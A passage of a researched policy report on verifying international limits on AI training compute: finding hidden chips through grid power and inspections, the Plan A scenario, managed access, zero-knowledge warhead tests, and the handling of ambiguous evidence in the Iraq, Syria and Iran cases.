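Rahman considers limits on internet speed too disruptive and thinks monitoring internet traffic would rarely work. He recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a registration rule that counts memory as well as processing power. That rule would make a 10^25 FLOP training run about 50 per cent more expensive. Rahman rates the registry and whistleblowers as highly effective against private developers, but he rates no measure as highly effective against a state.

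Whistleblowers might expose a developer's secret project, but would be less likely to if the government were behind it. Suppose a developer uses 131 sites for two years, two people at each site know about the project, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is over 99 per cent. If the government is behind the project and fear reduces each person's chance to 1 in 10,000 per year, the overall chance falls to about 5 per cent.

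### Searching through the power grid

Small sites are hard to see from above, but they can be detected by their electricity use. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night than during the day, while a training site runs around the clock. In one sample of 796 large buildings, only six had demand that steady. A site with its own electricity meter would therefore be easy to notice.

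Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each used roughly 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the network with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. However, this method detects stolen power, so it would miss someone training an AI model on electricity they had paid for.

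A more careful developer would put the chips in a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes the business would have to use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, or the increase would be obvious. About 235,000 sites in the United States use enough to hide 16 H100s. Meter readings cannot show which of these sites have hidden chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random.

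In the central case, a developer needs 131 such sites to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two years. Under the sampling rule for nuclear containers, inspectors need to visit about 5,300 of 235,000 sites in those two years, or about 2,650 a year, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 131. By comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

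Smaller training runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. The table shows Parshall's results for a developer whose sites have enough memory.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | 128-chip sites | Inspections a year | 2,048-chip sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
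| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Detecting a 10^25 FLOP training run hidden at 13 small sites would take about 24,000 inspections a year. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the developer in Rahman's scenario would need only two sites for a run of about that size. Finding one of those two among 235,000 possible sites would take about 91,000 inspections a year, so random visits could not realistically enforce the limit. Larger sites are easier to find because fewer than a thousand businesses could conceal 2,048 chips, and inspectors could visit nearly all of those businesses within two years.

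Finishing faster would not help the developer much. Completing the 10^26 run in one year instead of two would take about 262 sites, and inspectors would still need roughly 2,650 visits a year to catch the run before it ended.

Rahman estimates that the same run would need 4,706 sites, compared with Parshall's 131. Parshall assumes an internet connection ten times as fast, does not limit memory in the central case, and corrected parts of Rahman's simulation. Restoring the memory limit raises Parshall's number only to 298, so most of the gap comes from the faster connection and the corrections. Fewer sites would be harder for inspectors to find. If the developer needed 4,706 sites, about 75 random visits a year would be enough to find one.

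All these inspection numbers depend on the favourable assumptions that the hidden chips use power from the grid and that every visit to a hidden site finds them. If inspectors missed the chips half the time, the central case would require about 5,300 visits a year and the 10^25 run about 48,000. Parshall also considers a case in which developers can hide small groups of chips in much larger businesses, which raises the numbers to 6,748 visits a year for a 10^26 run and 39,966 for a 10^25 run.

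Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the American grid data. That is reasonable when the US government is searching for a private company's secret project, but not when China suspects the US government itself, which could falsify the records or place the chips at a military base with its own generator. To use this method on each other, the two countries would need independent access to the meters and the right to enter thousands of private businesses, and neither country has offered anything like that.

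### Plan A and the missing 1.5 per cent

A different response is to accept that some chips will stay hidden and make sure they are too few to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, takes this approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 and summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others.

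The plan assumes that the other side hides the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly argues that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. He also argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

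The argument depends on how small the hidden stock of chips is relative to the declared stock. If one side hid 1.5 per cent of today's chips, the declared projects would still have about 66 times as much compute. If the declared stock then doubled every year for three years and no more chips were hidden, the hidden share would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The covert project could copy published research, which companies would share openly under Plan A, but this would not give it more chips.

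However, 1.5 per cent is still about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about seven weeks. The hidden project could therefore break every compute limit discussed so far. This is tolerable under Plan A because supervised companies continue to develop stronger models, so the hidden project remains behind them. If an agreement stopped development altogether, as MIRI proposes, the hidden project would have no competitors and might take the lead with the same chips.

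The 98.5 per cent figure is also an untested forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have already taken about 3 per cent of the world's chips to China, twice the share that Plan A predicts would remain hidden. The comparison is not exact, because the authorities would find many smuggled chips if the Chinese government helped them look. But the plan has to work even if that government is hiding chips itself.

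Better algorithms could also undermine the argument. If efficiency improved by only 50 per cent a year, then after six years 300,000 hidden chips could do what takes about 3.4 million today. The declared projects would improve too and keep their lead, but that lead would give little protection if the hidden project became capable of causing a catastrophe on its own. Plan A's supporters accept that the plan can work only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten says that once developers can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could be reliable.

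A government that expects an agreement can also start hiding chips before it takes effect. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct years of sales and resales, some through companies that no longer exist. A chip registry set up before negotiations begin would give them a much better starting point, even if it initially covered only new chips.

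## Letting inspectors see enough without exposing secrets

A search for hidden chips could take foreign inspectors into military bases and private companies with other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of exposing such secrets is the main obstacle to arms control of every kind. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. They seldom do, and fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why. A government could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors, but this might also show a rival where it is weak and how to attack it.

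### How much access both sides can accept

An agreement must give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting government would do better to break the agreement and use what it had learned. Suppose, for illustration, that each site opened to inspectors adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching a violation, and that this chance must reach 60 per cent. The inspected state must then open at least six sites. Suppose also that each site adds 5 units to the inspecting state's gain from a surprise attack, and that it would attack if the gain exceeded 35 units. The inspected state can then safely open no more than seven sites.

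Inspecting six or seven sites would suit both sides. But if the sites are military bases and each inspection adds 10 points to the gain from an attack, the safe maximum falls to three. Then no level of access is both reassuring and safe, even if both governments would prefer an agreement to an arms race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if access revealed nothing useful for war, some agreement would always be possible, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

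Their evidence begins with the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could track battleships, which took years to build, often in the open. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

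Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after 1991 mostly concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons work, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

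The talks that led to the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles show how governments can get around this problem. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. It later proposed intrusive monitoring of a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' secrecy was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

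The Iraqi case supports the theory less well than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They think the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had been safe for the regime, but a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied with proof that he had no weapons. They also rely largely on what officials believed at the time to judge how dangerous access was. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that such beliefs can change, as the Soviet leaders' did, so the theory is better at explaining past failures than at predicting new ones. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that rivals must be willing in principle to strike a deal before the details of inspection matter.

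Governments can also protect their secrets by keeping inspectors out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes checking a US-Russian nuclear agreement with satellites and other remote sensors, because Russia opposes intrusive visits. Remote monitoring would probably reveal a large build-up of missiles, but not extra warheads inside existing ones.

### When better analysis exposes more

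Arms control practitioners tend to dislike having their work described as intelligence collection, though many recognise the connection, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley argues that AI strengthens this connection, because software that can find a violation in monitoring data can also find other information. Reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory starts a major experiment, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could learn more by combining these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspecting state could also store the data and analyse them years later with better software.

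Daley expects this to set off a cycle. A government that fears such analysis will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will use that doubt to demand more access, and the first government will then have more to fear.

Better software can make agreement harder if it improves espionage more than detection. If it doubled both in the first example above, inspectors would need only three sites, and three would also be the safe maximum, so an agreement would still be possible. If it doubled detection but tripled the gain from an attack, they would need three sites, but the safe maximum would be two. Daley does not measure either effect. Satellites give some reason for optimism, since better pictures from space allowed the superpowers to limit missiles in 1972 without inspectors.

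His remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that the inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of relying on a promise to ignore unrelated secrets. He considers this unproven for AI data centres against a hostile state. But negotiators and physicists have worked on the same problem for chemical plants and nuclear warheads.

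### Managed access at a chemical site

Managed access means negotiated rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host covers or withholds unrelated secrets. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which sets this timetable for an undeclared site:

| Hours after the team enters the country | Latest time for each step |
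|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The government learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The government starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The government accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits itself |
| 108 | The team gets inside |

The boundary, or perimeter, determines which exits the team watches. The accusing state draws it, and it must run at least 10 metres outside any building without cutting through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole area requested. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's line becomes final.

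While they negotiate, inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They can also inspect departing vehicles, though the host may limit how closely they look. They are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site, so somebody could carry out a small sample or a memory stick.

Inside the site, the host may remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking samples for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, which protects the recipe of a commercial product. For buildings it considers sensitive, the host can insist on random selective access, in which inspectors see only an agreed number of buildings but choose which ones. If a site has 20 buildings and three contain evidence of a violation, inspectors who choose five at random have a 60 per cent chance of entering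 at least one of the three. If only one building contains evidence, the chance is 25 per cent. Because the host doesn't know which buildings the inspectors will choose, it would have to remove the evidence from every building to be sure of hiding a violation.

A host that refuses full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may protect national security but not use that right to hide a violation. If it still denies access, the inspectors cannot force entry and can only report what happened. No challenge inspection has yet tested these rules.

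### Information barriers

Covering a secret object doesn't help when inspectors need to check the object itself. Under an agreement to dismantle warheads, for example, inspectors must confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Measuring the container's radiation would show whether it does, but could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes such a measurement, analyses it internally and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

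In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish attribute tests, which check agreed properties, from template tests, which compare the whole object with a reference warhead. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an attribute test between 1996 and 2002 that checked for plutonium of a suitable composition and above a minimum mass. The host knows exactly what such a test will miss. If the minimum were 500 g, a host could remove 3 kg from a 4 kg core and still pass. A template test is harder to fool, but it has to handle much more secret information, and both sides have to trust the electronics that hide it.

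### A warhead test that never records the warhead

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a template test that never records the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The test sends neutrons through a warhead towards an array of detectors filled with tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble, and the bubbles form an image of the warhead. To hide this image, the host fills the detectors beforehand with bubbles that form its photographic negative.

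The test works as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total for each detector, such as 5,000 bubbles, and on a reference warhead that both accept as genuine.
2. The host secretly prepares two identical arrays. Each detector gets 5,000 bubbles minus the number it should gain from a genuine warhead.
3. The inspectors choose at random which array to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
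4. Neutrons pass through both objects for the same length of time.
5. The inspectors count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000.

The table gives invented numbers for three detectors. In the altered warhead, a metal part lets more neutrons through to detector B.

| Detector | Preloaded bubbles | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by an altered warhead | Total |
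|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| B | 1,900 | 3,100 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 5,400 |
| C | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

Neutrons arrive at random, so a total of 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 71, the square root of 5,000. The extra 400 bubbles at detector B are more than five times that, so the inspectors would notice them. With the genuine warhead, they would see three totals near 5,000 and learn nothing about its shape.

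The preloaded numbers need random variation too. If the host always put exactly 3,800 bubbles in detector A, only the number of new bubbles, around 1,200, would vary, and repeated totals would have a standard deviation of about 35. Inspectors could estimate the secret 1,200 from that figure.

The random choice in the third step means the host can't rely on a special array to hide a fake. The host could preload detector B with 1,500 bubbles so that the fake brought the total to 5,000. But if the inspectors placed that array behind the reference warhead, its total would be 4,600, and the fake would show 5,400 with the other array. The host would escape detection half the time in one round, and about 3 per cent of the time in five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) similarly gives the inspectors' confidence as 50 per cent after one round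 and 95 per cent after five.

In the 2014 computer simulations, the test could detect changes such as replacing tungsten rings with lead, but physicists had not yet built it. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* reports that Glaser wanted to check whether anyone could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one, since an inspector who could would see the hidden image.

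Two years later Sébastien Philippe and colleagues described an experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used detectors without electronics to confirm whether two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes were identical, without revealing the objects' shape or composition. In 2018 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method, which hides the signal by passing it through a foil of secret composition. It distinguished objects containing depleted uranium from copies containing lead instead. These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects, but they don't show that either method would protect a real warhead's secrets during an inspection.

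In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal and found that mistakes could reveal the secret. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would read 3,800, 1,900 and 1,000, and could subtract each from 5,000 to get the image. If the warhead were slightly out of position, its edges would show up as pairs of high and low counts. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many tests.

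Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host examine the results first. To prevent the host from changing them, the inspectors would photograph the detectors without looking and leave the film undeveloped. Once the host was satisfied that nothing had leaked, the inspectors would develop the film and compare it with the detectors. A host could still refuse to release a result that exposed a fake, so the parties would need to agree in advance how many refusals to accept.

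Marleau and colleagues also point out that the test proves only that objects match. If every container held the same dummy, all of them would pass. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they trust, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile, and they need assurance that nobody has swapped or altered it between tests.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

With any measuring device, the host worries that a hidden transmitter or memory will carry secrets away, and the inspectors worry that the device will indicate a pass no matter what is in the container. Building the device can reassure only the side that builds it. The host usually keeps the device between visits and so has time to tamper with it.

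One response is for both sides to design the device together. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, jointly designed and built an information barrier in a project that began in 2007. Each side then knows how the device should work, but the unit used in an inspection may still differ from the design.

Choosing units at random helps reveal tampering. Suppose the host brings ten supposedly identical units, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of using it and a 90 per cent chance of dismantling it. If the host has rigged all ten, they will certainly dismantle a rigged unit. When the inspectors supply the equipment, the host can choose which unit to use and search the others for transmitters. In both cases, the side that did not build the units should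 choose, and only after the other side has delivered them. The host would normally keep the unit used for the measurement, in case it had stored something secret. Marleau and colleagues see an advantage in the zero-knowledge test because its detectors contain nothing secret after a successful measurement, so the inspectors could take them away and examine them.

Dismantling a device reveals tampering only if an expert would recognise it. Cankaya and colleagues list attacks that are very hard to see, such as changing the impurities that control how a transistor behaves, or replacing one of the chips inside a sealed package. Publishing the design lets both sides look for flaws in it, but somebody must still confirm that the chip matches the published design. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scan of a chip with its design files is an unsolved problem in AI verification.

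Simpler equipment gives an attacker fewer places to hide anything. The bubble detectors need no electronics for the measurement itself. Physicists have built an information barrier using the type of processor in the Apple II, a home computer from 1977. That processor has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers had no reason to expect that it would be used to inspect warheads. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so AI verification can rely on such simplicity only if separate, simpler devices do the checking.

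### Keeping AI secrets during a check

AI developers mainly want to protect their model weights (the numbers a model has learned), their training code and their customers' data. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. In the checks based on network taps, the secure facility that reruns the work acts as an information barrier, so both sides must trust its equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that the two sides guard together. A facility holding several rivals' secrets would be an attractive target, and ordinary carelessness could also expose them. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that DeepSeek once left a database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet.

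Giving inspectors only the hash of a record does not protect the record if it is short or predictable. If a customer's message is one of a million likely phrases, an inspector can hash all million and find the match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing it, but needs to keep the number so that the record can be checked against its hash later.

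Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for the secure facility in some checks. Cryptographers have devised proofs that a hidden model produced a certain output, or that hidden training data and code produced a certain model. But Chiesa and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every check that depends on outside judgement or experiment. Suppose a developer says that a panel of biologists has read its secret model's answers and judged them harmless. The inspectors can't ask the panel about those answers without knowing them, and if they don't ask, a dishonest developer can invent the verdict and send exactly the messages an honest one would. The proof treats the panel's verdicts as random, so some particular checks may still be possible.

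Chiesa and colleagues propose getting around this by having the panel cryptographically sign each verdict. The developer can then prove it has a signed verdict of "harmless" without showing the inspectors what the panel read. But the panel still sees the answers, and both governments have to trust it to keep them secret and sign only honest verdicts.

To protect customer data, cloud companies offer confidential computing, in which a chip processes the data in an area that the data centre's operator cannot read. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also points out that a model's outputs still carry information from the customer's request and may reveal more than intended. Complete secrecy would prevent a company from monitoring for dangerous use, so OpenAI has designed an automated review that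 releases only predefined safety signals.

| Secret | How a check can protect it | What may leak anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Inspectors hold only a hash; the model runs in a secure facility | The model's size and abilities; with enough test answers, material for training an imitation |
| Training code and data | Software repeats part of the training and reports only whether it matches | When runs took place and how large they were; details that people need to see after a mismatch |
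| Customer data | Protected areas on the chip; random numbers added before hashing | How many people use the service and when; private details repeated in outputs |

A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a secret. If inspectors can ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of compute, and can choose the amount each time, each answer can halve the range of possibilities. Ten answers narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size, and twenty to about a millionth. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them. A single answer every three months would reveal little about a laboratory's schedule, but a developer with 10,000 H100s could break some of the proposed compute limits in about two weeks, long before the next answer.

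## Judging ambiguous evidence and responding to a violation

When a warhead fails its test or a training record does not match its hash, inspectors have reason to ask questions, but the result alone does not show whether the other side has cheated. Several decisions come before any penalty, and inspectors make only the early ones.

### Who decides at each step

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention |
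|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Inspectors find it and grade it | OPCW inspectors or another member raise it |
| Clarification | IAEA staff ask the state to explain | The suspect has 10 days to answer |
| Further access | The director general asks; the board can declare access "essential and urgent", which obliges the state to agree | Any member can demand a challenge inspection |
| Technical report | The director general reports to the board | OPCW staff report the facts to the Executive Council |
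| Judgement | Board of Governors, by majority | Executive Council, by two-thirds of all its members |
| Response | The board can cut off aid and recommend that the agency's general conference suspend the state's membership rights; the Security Council can impose sanctions | The conference of members can suspend rights and recommend joint measures; the Security Council can impose sanctions |

IAEA inspectors use the term "discrepancy" for a small inconsistency, such as a difference between a plant's ledger and what they saw. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a discrepancy involving a significant quantity of material becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the director general. Refusing access or altering a plant without reporting it also counts as an anomaly. The state always gets a chance to explain first.

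The IAEA's board can choose whether to report a state. The agency's statute, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, says inspectors "shall" report any non-compliance upwards, but the model safeguards agreement says only that the board "may" report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. By 2020 the board had considered eight cases. It found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria non-compliant and reported them to the Security Council for action. It reported Romania and Libya for information only, because both had admitted what they had done and were correcting it, and it did not report Egypt or South Korea.

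The board also chooses when to act. Agency staff described Iran's "failures to report" in writing in June 2003 but avoided the word "non-compliance". The board used the word in September 2005 and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, 32 months after the staff's first written report.

A state that keeps inspectors out can still be held to account. According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, refusing to cooperate can itself be non-compliance, and the board can act when the agency cannot rule out diversion.

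The Chemical Weapons Convention has firmer deadlines. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a government that finds a suspected violator's answer inadequate can ask again, and can call for a special session of all members if the doubt remains after 60 days. The treaty is vaguer about who makes the final judgment on compliance. According to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide.

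In practice the OPCW has reserved accusations for serious matters. At the end of 1999, almost a third of its members had still not submitted their initial declarations. The organisation treated such failures as "implementation deficiencies" and sent help, which avoided quarrels with governments that were merely disorganised.

### Rare violations and false alarms

When violations are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 sites and five of them are breaking it. A test that catches 95 per cent of violators but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites will produce about five true alarms and 100 false ones.

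Inspectors can then apply a second test to only the flagged sites. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will clear 99 of the 100 innocent sites and still flag four or five of the guilty ones. If both tests make the same mistakes, the second will flag all 100 innocent sites again.

| Evidence against a site | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
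|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Two independent tests | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
| Two tests, with half the false alarms from a shared cause | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Two tests that always make the same errors | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |

A power meter and a heat sensor would both flag a data centre that was running a large climate simulation, because both measure how heavily its chips are used. An interview with an engineer would add more evidence than a third sensor of the same kind. Requiring two positive tests also lowers the chance of catching a given violator from 95 to about 90 per cent.

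Before any test, the odds that a given site is guilty are about 1 to 2,000. A positive result is 95 times as likely from a guilty site as from an innocent one, so it multiplies the odds by 95, to about 1 to 21. A second, independent positive result multiplies them by 95 again, to about 4.5 to 1. The same reasoning works for evidence that nobody can measure precisely. If innocent parties behave in some way nearly as often as guilty ones, that behaviour barely changes the odds, however suspicious it looks.

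### Iraq before the 2003 war

In August 2002 the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November after four years away. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The American government had cited Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes and a supposed uranium deal with Niger as evidence of one. The agency thought the tubes were for rockets, and the documents describing the uranium deal were fakes.

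Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspectors, was less reassuring. Iraq's records did not account for about 6,500 chemical bombs containing roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent. But he warned the council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", and asked for some more months. The invasion began on 20 March. American search teams later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

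The missing bombs were a gap in a material balance, like plutonium that a reprocessing plant cannot account for. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove they were gone even when it wanted to. Many officials in Washington treated any weapons Iraq could not account for as still in its possession.

They read Iraq's obstruction in the same way, although it partly served to protect Saddam himself. How strongly obstruction suggested guilt depends on how likely an innocent Iraq would have been to obstruct too. Suppose an analyst initially considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and thinks a guilty regime would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time. Obstruction then raises the probability of guilt to only 60 per cent if the analyst thinks an innocent but frightened regime would obstruct 60 per cent of the time, but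 to 90 per cent if the analyst thinks innocent regimes obstruct 10 per cent of the time.

Suppose inspectors with a 70 per cent chance of finding a real programme search and find nothing. The first analyst's estimate falls to 31 per cent, but the second's falls only to 73 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions. An analyst who believed that Iraq could hide anything would not revise the estimate at all, however many inspections found nothing.

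*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of American intelligence on Iraq, argues that something like this happened when the CIA concentrated on the small part of the nuclear programme that remained unknown and never seriously considered that inspectors had dismantled the rest. The study attributes this to politics going back to the early 1990s, when American governments had already settled on Iraq as a leading enemy, though it acknowledges that many of the documents are still secret.

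Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Security Council that several sources had described mobile germ laboratories, but the claim rested mainly on one defector in Germany, who later admitted making it up.

Iraq's history of lying made suspicion reasonable in 2002, but it did not justify certainty. The inspections were still producing new evidence when the war cut them short.

### Syria and the veto

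In Syria, investigators had strong evidence of violations, but governments could not agree on a response. At first, OPCW teams could say only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify the culprits. The OPCW released some of its staff to take part (International Peace Institute, 2017). By October 2017 the mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks.

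Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. They had not gone because the town was too dangerous, but they had compared the sarin with Syria's old stock and found that the ingredients matched. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Between 24 October and 17 November that year, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism's mandate, and the mechanism closed.

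Other members then moved the work to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let it attribute attacks itself. Trapp, writing in 2019, describes a growing controversy over whether this was wise or even legal. The OPCW's new attribution team reported in April 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces had carried out attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The team later also blamed Syria for the 2018 attack at Douma, and an earlier OPCW report on that attack is still disputed.

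In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. The motion got 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference of members suspended its voting rights, four years after the attacks. As Wasil notes, any stronger measure had to go through the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, six months before the joint mechanism assigned blame. A government that can punish a violation on its own may therefore do so before anyone neutral has judged the evidence, while countries without that power depend on a council that a single veto can block. Great powers face even less risk of punishment themselves. When the United States accused Russian forces in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, it imposed its own sanctions,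 but Wasil writes that there had been no official OPCW investigation by November.

### The finding against Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. DW reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and that two members did not vote. The resolution, which Rauf quotes, cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites.

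The finding was narrow, because the work at those sites had ended in the early 2000s. The agency's report, on which the board relied, found no credible indications of a current, organised weapons programme. But it also said the agency could not give an assurance that Iran's work was wholly peaceful. Iran responded the same day by announcing another enrichment plant and better centrifuges for Fordow.

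Israel attacked on 13 June. Alvira, in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, says the finding apparently began an escalation that ended in the air strikes. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility* likewise suggests that the agency may have raised tensions. Such a campaign takes more than a day to prepare, so the vote did not set it in motion, but Israel could now point to a new official finding. The agency's rules do not provide for such a response. Resolutions by its member states, cited in IAEA (2025), call any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law.

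Further votes have not brought inspectors back. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that a resolution in November 2025 prompted Iran to cancel its agreement on resuming inspections. The board passed another resolution in June 2026, by 21 to 3, and referred Iran to the Security Council in September, by 23 to 3. Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions* predicted that the referral would have little effect.

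Iran's deputy foreign minister complained before the June vote that America wanted to turn the results of its own attack "into a case" against Iran, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*. Iran's ambassador said in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible" but that Iran had not suspended its obligations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this view, Iran opened its sites to inspectors for two decades and the same sites were bombed, so other governments will conclude that accepting inspections does not protect their sites from attack.

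Western governments draw the opposite conclusion. In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reports. If an attack released a state from inspection, that state could hide an unknown quantity of near-weapons-grade uranium indefinitely. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

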